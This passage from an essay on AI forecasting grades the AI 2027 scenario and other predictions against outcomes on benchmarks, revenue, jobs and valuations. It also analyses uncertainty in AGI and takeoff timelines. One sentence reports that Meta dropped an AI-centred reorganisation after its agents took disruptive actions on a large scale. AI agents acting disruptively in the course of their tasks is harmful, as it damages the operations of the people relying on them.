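The group grades the new scenario by estimating how fast each quantity has moved relative to the forecast. In the scenario, a company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, and the group scored valuation at 44% of the forecast pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo uses 75% as his working figure.

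| Item | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | A curve leading to superhuman coding in March 2027 | 1.04 times the pace of that curve, but 0.66 times the pace of the published one, which contained an error |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion in late 2025, $38 billion in September 2026 | About $20 billion (OpenAI), then about $65 billion (Anthropic) |
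| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025, $1 trillion in April 2026 | Late for the first, about on time for the second |
| Computing power | Rapid growth, including larger training runs | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |
| Lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China | About six months behind, with a national push in mid-2026 | About seven months behind, with no sign of the push |
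| Security at the leading company | Protection against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff | Not yet secure against current AI agents |

(The revenue comparison for September 2026 is Todd's.)

The authors think their biggest error was overestimating public attention to AI. They had expected many more Americans to worry about AI by now, but the survey they chose shows no increase. The AI Digest's forecasters also guessed too high. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Public attention hardly matters for the date of AGI, since a lack of it doesn't slow research. Including it in the average makes the scenario look further behind on capability than it is.

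How much AI speeds up research matters far more. In February, this speedup was growing at only 17% of the forecast pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts saw this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast had failed, while data centres and benchmark scores were raising the average. Kokotajlo replied that the speedup had grown about as fast as expected, but from a lower starting point than the group had estimated in April 2025. His explanation is plausible, but overestimating the starting point is still a forecasting error. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate for Anthropic that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the forecast. Nobody observes the speedup directly, so this item could go from the weakest on the scorecard to one of the strongest within a year.

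The overall percentage also depends on how the predictions are averaged and which ones are included. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions in the February grading concerned computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August the group dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 coding benchmark, one of the scenario's clearest misses. Dropping older predictions is reasonable, but it makes the rise from 65% to 75% harder to interpret.

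A score of 75% is a decent result for a scenario that its authors deliberately set earlier than their median dates. However, they have graded only the ordinary part, which doesn't include the 2027 acceleration that gives the scenario its name.

An outsider has done a similar check of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades three of Aschenbrenner's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to call, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong.

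### Jobs lagged while revenue ran ahead

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. Ten years later, the number of radiologists has grown. A magazine report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) found that AI had changed their work without replacing them. Hinton treated reading scans, which AI does fairly well, as the whole job.

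Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss, along with Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025. But joining the workforce has no defined threshold. *AI 2027* made a similar claim, that coding AIs would function more like employees in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, judging the same year and mostly the same products, graded that claim as fairly accurate. They cited the rapid growth of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $500 million a year by September.

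Replacing people with agents was still difficult in 2026. According to a report summarised by AI Forecast Ledger, Meta abandoned a plan to reorganise around AI, which would have cut some teams by 60%, after its agents had taken disruptive actions on a large scale.

Forecasts of AI revenue, by contrast, were too low. The AI Digest's forecasters had very short timelines, yet they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19 billion.

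Revenue again grew faster than forecast in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. (The two companies count sales through partners differently, so a careful forecasting question would have to specify the method.) Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the frontier companies may turn out too high. Use of AI at work has also grown faster than expected, though by a smaller margin. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

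Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy by now, and they were right. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and neither GDP nor total employment has shown a large effect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* does list substantial gains on particular tasks, of 14–15% in customer support and 26% in software development. AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. In August, AI Forecast Ledger listed a Stanford study that found entry-level employment down 19% in the fields most affected by AI, but as with the earlier 13% estimate, it is unclear whether AI caused the drop.

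Forecasters deserve little credit for being right about GDP, because almost everyone expected the same thing. Even *AI 2027* predicts no economic upheaval before 2027.

### Whether the record justifies earlier AGI dates

Todd finds that nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, while AI Forecast Ledger finds that four of the five predictions it has settled expected faster progress. The findings differ mostly because the two sources score different forecasts. Todd looks mainly at panels and surveys, where people answer set questions. AI Forecast Ledger records the most prominent public predictions, which are rarely moderate. The one prediction it scored as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was about capability.

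Timing causes a subtler bias. If an event forecast for 2054 happens in 2026, we know immediately that the forecast was too late, but we would have to wait until 2054 to learn that it was too early. The first long-range forecasts to be settled will therefore always be ones that predicted too late a date, even if the whole set is well calibrated. The mathematics forecast was badly wrong, but anyone who looks only at settled forecasts will overestimate how wrong long-range forecasts generally are.

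There are also fewer independent questions than there seem to be. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all rose faster than expected for largely the same reason, which is that the quicker trend after 2024 continued. If $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.4.

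This greatly affects how far anyone should change their mind. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a world with AGI in the early 2030s and 70% to a slower one, and thinks an underestimate is three times as likely in the fast world. One underestimate would raise the 30% to 56%, and five independent ones would raise it to 99%. Todd's formal forecasts are even weaker evidence. Three of the five outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and if those were 80% ranges on independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more about a quarter of the time.

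In the best direct test of the lesson, Epoch AI compared the AI Digest forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight lead could easily be chance. One reason is that people can agree on benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, for example, expects later dates than Lifland largely because he doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards full automation.

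*Second Thoughts* goes further and argues that the explosive and gradual views of AI barely differ in their predictions until strong AGI arrives. Lifland objects that there will be useful evidence before then, although it may need careful interpretation. METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace is a good example, and it moved his forecast far more than any benchmark score had. Unlike a record of underestimated test scores, it tests a particular mechanism, AI speeding up AI research.

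Longer track records are rare and mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the forecasts 352 researchers gave Katja Grace's team in 2016, covering 32 milestones, looked about right overall six years later. Cotra's 2020 forecast of when companies could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI did worse. In a retrospective quoted in the comments on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year when the better figure was about 200%. Over ten years, efficiency grows 14-fold at 30% a year and 59,000-fold at 200%. The rate of algorithmic improvement was poorly measured and spoiled an otherwise good forecast, though Cotra had said at the time that it was the number she trusted least.

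Scaling distant forecasts by the error in recent ones gives absurd results. In May 2026 LEAP's experts thought AI was about four years from an eight-hour time horizon, but it seems to have taken six months, an eighth of the time. They thought AGI was 24 years away, and dividing that by eight would bring it forward to 2029. No single benchmark can justify a shift of 21 years, particularly when much of the expected wait presumably reflects judgement, reliability and other things the benchmark doesn't measure.

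It is more defensible to revise each kind of forecast separately. Forecasts of next year's test scores should now start from the faster trend, because forecasters who expected slower progress were wrong. Forecasts of AGI around 2050 should probably move some years earlier, because they rested partly on the expectation that hard intellectual problems would take decades to solve, and in mathematics they didn't. The record gives no comparable reason to move up forecasts of whole occupations disappearing, which have so far been too early.

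## Why the forecasts stay so uncertain

A forecaster could correct every past mistake and still have an 80% interval several decades wide. Some of that uncertainty comes from quantities that somebody could measure. Measurement would do little to reduce the rest, which comes from vague questions, political decisions that haven't been made, and chance.

### Where the spread comes from

Careful wording, rather than more data, can remove differences in definition. The largest example is the gap of nearly 70 years between the dates survey respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). Even an agreed definition doesn't show how close AI is to meeting it, because AI's abilities are so uneven. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the April 2026 review of methods by the research organisation RAND, gives the example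 of a system that beats people in 80% of fields, which could be very close to AGI or very far from it depending on the other 20%.

Data helps most with unknown parameters, such as how fast the time horizon doubles. If it doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, AI reaches a three-work-year horizon about three years earlier, and another year of measurements should show whether the faster pace is lasting. But nobody can measure the horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers until AI has replaced some.

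Doubt about which model is right shrinks more slowly, because rival models often fit the same past data. The RAND review suggests what to watch in three such disputes. For whether scaling up present methods can produce AGI, the evidence to watch is whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, not just score higher on benchmarks. For takeoff, the review suggests tracking how much AI research AI does, though AI might need to do a rising share just to maintain the old pace. Data will probably help least on diffusion, according to the review. The small productivity effects so far are consistent both with firms being slow to absorb AI and with large gains coming after years of reorganisation, as they did with electricity.

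Some of the missing evidence already exists inside companies. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report and withheld a dataset that would suit takeoff models very well. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but published only the totals. Releasing the details would narrow outsiders' estimates but probably wouldn't produce agreement, since people in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions about timelines from the same data.

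No measurement of AI can settle whether governments will pause its development or tighten controls on chips. Forecasters often deal with this by assuming it away. Sentinel, a team of forecasters, gives 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, with a median of 2039, on condition that there is no catastrophe and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to add a view about politics. Suppose a long pause has a 30% chance and would cut the probability of superintelligence by 2039 from 50% to 20%. The overall probability is then

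$$0.7 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 41\%.$$

Forecasts can also influence the outcome. An alarming one might lead to a pause in AI development that makes it wrong, or attract enough investment to make it come true. Chip companies, for example, came to treat Moore's law as a schedule they had to keep.

### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* separates each expert's own doubt from the disagreement among experts. On many questions, panellists gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The researchers fitted a distribution to each person's answers and pooled the distributions. If expert $i$'s distribution has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the pooled variance is

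$$\text{average of } \sigma_i^2 \;+\; \text{variance of } \mu_i.$$

The variance in the forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and from disagreement between experts. Across the questions in the first three waves that allowed the two to be separated, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

If talking brought everyone on the panel to the same central estimate but left each person's own uncertainty unchanged, the standard deviation would fall by only about 30%. Talking might not produce even that agreement, since superforecasters and experts in an earlier tournament on existential risk still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion.

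The half-and-half split is an average across quite different questions. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance in forecasts of the share of new-drug revenue in 2030 that would come from drugs discovered with AI. It accounted for 47% in forecasts of the share of work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030.

The panellists' professions explain very little of their disagreement. Comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists were statistically significant in 32 of 408 cases, not much more than chance would produce. Most of the disagreement is therefore among people with similar training. However, none of these questions asked when AGI will arrive. The distributions were also fitted to only three points per person, so their tails depend partly on assumptions.

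### How uncertainty adds up along a chain

Before a typical firm like the bookkeeper's uses a small model for her work, a frontier model has to become capable of the job, a small model has to catch up, and firms have to adopt it. The ranges below for how long each stage might take are illustrative, and the calculation treats these times as independent and lognormally distributed.

| Stage | 10th to 90th percentile | Median | Share of total variance |
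|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model can do the job | 1 to 15 years | 3.9 years | 55.3% |
| A small model catches up | 0.5 to 2 years | 1.0 year | 0.3% |
| Firms adopt it | 3 to 20 years | 7.7 years | 44.5% |

For a lognormal with median $m$,

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(P_{90}/P_{10})}{2.563}, \qquad \text{variance} = m^2 e^{\sigma^2}\bigl(e^{\sigma^2}-1\bigr),$$

and the variances of independent stages add up.

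The three stages together have a median of about 15 years and an 80% interval of roughly 7 to 32 years. Adding their medians gives less than 13 years, which is too short because each stage's distribution has a long right tail. Adding the low ends and the high ends of their intervals gives 4.5 to 37 years, which is too wide because the stages are unlikely to be all fast or all slow.

Uncertainty about the timing of frontier capability accounts for about 55% of the forecast's variance, and uncertainty about adoption for about 45%. Knowing the exact date of frontier capability would reduce the standard deviation from 13 years to just under 9, but knowing exactly how long small models lag behind the frontier would hardly change it.

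These shares depend heavily on the ranges. If the 90th percentile for frontier capability were 30 years instead of 15, that stage would account for 92% of the variance. Someone who accepts the LEAP panel's median of 2050 for AGI might prefer the longer tail, although bookkeeping requires much less capability than AGI. The small-model lag contributes so little only because its range, which comes from benchmarks, is narrow. If general capability depends on scale, the lag on real work could be anywhere from 6 months to 15 years, and with that range this stage would account for more than half of the variance.

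The stages may also be correlated. AI that arrives early because it accelerated its own development might also be adopted quickly because it is good at installing itself. A war or a recession could delay both stages. A correlation of 0.3 between frontier timing and adoption raises the standard deviation from 13 years to about 15. But the correlation could be negative. If capable models arrive in 2028, firms will have had little time to prepare, whereas by 2041 they might have spent 15 years rebuilding their work around weaker agents. A correlation of −0.3 lowers the standard deviation to about 11 years.

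Adding the stages also assumes that adoption starts only when the small model is ready. If firms start preparing now, while the technology is still developing, the wait is the longer of the two periods rather than their sum, and the median falls from 15 years to about 10. A firm that rents a frontier model can skip the small-model stage. This shortens the wait by about a year but leaves the spread almost unchanged, because frontier timing and adoption are still uncertain.

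### Why feedback makes dates fragile

Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or faster growth, uncertainty widens so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions. They estimate that effective compute grows 10-fold a year. If the true rate could be anywhere from 5-fold to 20-fold, the possible levels after ten years differ by a factor of about a million. The time needed to reach a given level varies much less. A ten-billion-fold increase takes about 14 years at the slowest rate and 8 at the fastest.

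Dates become fragile when growth feeds back on itself. With $r$ again the number of doublings in software efficiency from each doubling of research effort, the time to multiply efficiency by $M$ is

$$\frac{1-M^{-\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon g}, \qquad \varepsilon = \beta(r-1),$$

where $g$ is the starting growth rate. When $r$ is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite after $1/(\varepsilon g)$, and this wait grows without limit as $r$ approaches 1. The table uses the settings that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, chose for illustration: $\beta = 1.01$ and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

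| $r$ | 1,000-fold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinite efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.1 | 2.7 years | 4.0 years | 5.4 years |
| 1.02 | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | 3.7 years | 7.5 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 5.4 years | 16 years | Never |
| 0.8 | 8.1 years | 41 years | Never |

Lowering $r$ from 1.1 to 0.8 delays a millionfold gain from 4 years to 41, but it delays a 1,000-fold gain by less than six years. The value of $r$ therefore matters mainly for distant milestones and barely affects a forecast of the next few doublings.

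Nobody knows $r$ to within 0.3. One estimate that Li and colleagues use has a 90% interval of about 0.73 to 2.09, which implies a 74% chance that $r$ is above 1. If it is, the median wait for infinite efficiency is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because the chance of waiting longer than $t$ falls only in proportion to $1/t$. Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

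Even if $r$ were known exactly, the forecast would still be uncertain because, in the model, improvements arrive at random times. If $r$ is 1.39 and each improvement doubles capability, the 90% range for the explosion is about 10 to 32 months.

The evidence also arrives late. By their formula, an ideal observer who sees every such improvement would need eight or nine of them to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5% error rate. After the ninth, less than a tenth of the originally expected wait would remain. Warning would come earlier if progress came in many small steps. Real observers have other information, but they also see the improvements less clearly.

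*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns to efficiency research at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), just above the threshold of 1 for an explosion in its model. An explosion also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough, and the central estimate for that condition is 3.45, well above the same threshold. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. According to the paper, this figure should not be treated as the probability of an explosion, because the simulations draw on ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

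The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. In this model, knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosions occur in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. But the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so even a precise measurement of efficiency gains would not settle the main dispute about bottlenecks.

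### Gaps in the methods

The RAND review finds that AGI forecasting lacks most of the checks that mature fields rely on. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can score forecasts of its date. An older analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions couldn't distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts'. The best-known forecasting models each come from one person or a small team, and independent researchers haven't systematically reproduced their results, checked their code for errors or tested other assumptions. Leading AI benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, and test questions leak into training data.

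The review rates the evidence by how consistent and independent it is. Trends in computing power and investment get a high rating, as does the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training compute, get a medium rating. Specific dates and forecasts of economic impact get a low one.

The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates is questionable. The review treats agreement among surveys, markets and models as strengthening the case, but it also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce the same errors in all three. The warning seems more persuasive. For example, Kwa took ranges for his simpler model from other forecasting models, and many forecasters revise their estimates in response to the same METR results.

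The review isn't a systematic survey of the literature, and language models wrote most of its prose, with four researchers directing and checking it. It also largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, so it doesn't work out what would happen if credit became scarce or technical progress stalled. Either could delay AGI well past most forecast dates.

One gap has narrowed since April. The review recommended that AI companies track how far AI automates their research and share the data with outside evaluators. METR's work at Anthropic is a start, but it covers only one company.

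### False precision and evasive caution

Critics of forecasting models object that exact results make guesses look like measurements. In the chain above, frontier timing accounts for 55.3% of the variance, but changing one invented number raises that share to 92%, so the decimal place is meaningless. A modeller who reports a specific month or a single percentage should also show how much it changes under other reasonable inputs.

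Forecasts made without a model still rely on guesses. Someone who simply says "not before 2050" has assumed something about the pace of progress, but nobody can check what. Readers can criticize a model's assumptions and see which ones matter. Without a model, it wouldn't be obvious that data on efficiency gains could be more useful than data on everything else in the calculation.

Another complaint is that forecasters give wide intervals to avoid committing themselves. This is fair when the interval is all they give, because almost nothing that happens in the next few years could count against a forecast of "sometime between 2028 and 2100". The LEAP researchers set up their panel partly because public arguments about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

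But a wide distribution still gives specific probabilities for the near future. The illustrative range of 1 to 15 years for frontier capability implies a 27% chance that a frontier model can do the bookkeeper's job by the end of 2028. If none can, that forecast gets a squared-error score of 0.07, where lower is better, and a sceptic who said 10% gets 0.01. If one can, the scores are 0.53 and 0.81. A forecaster who publishes the whole curve can be scored this way every year, while one who gives only a range of several decades, and won't put a probability on the next two years, is avoiding a commitment that could be checked.
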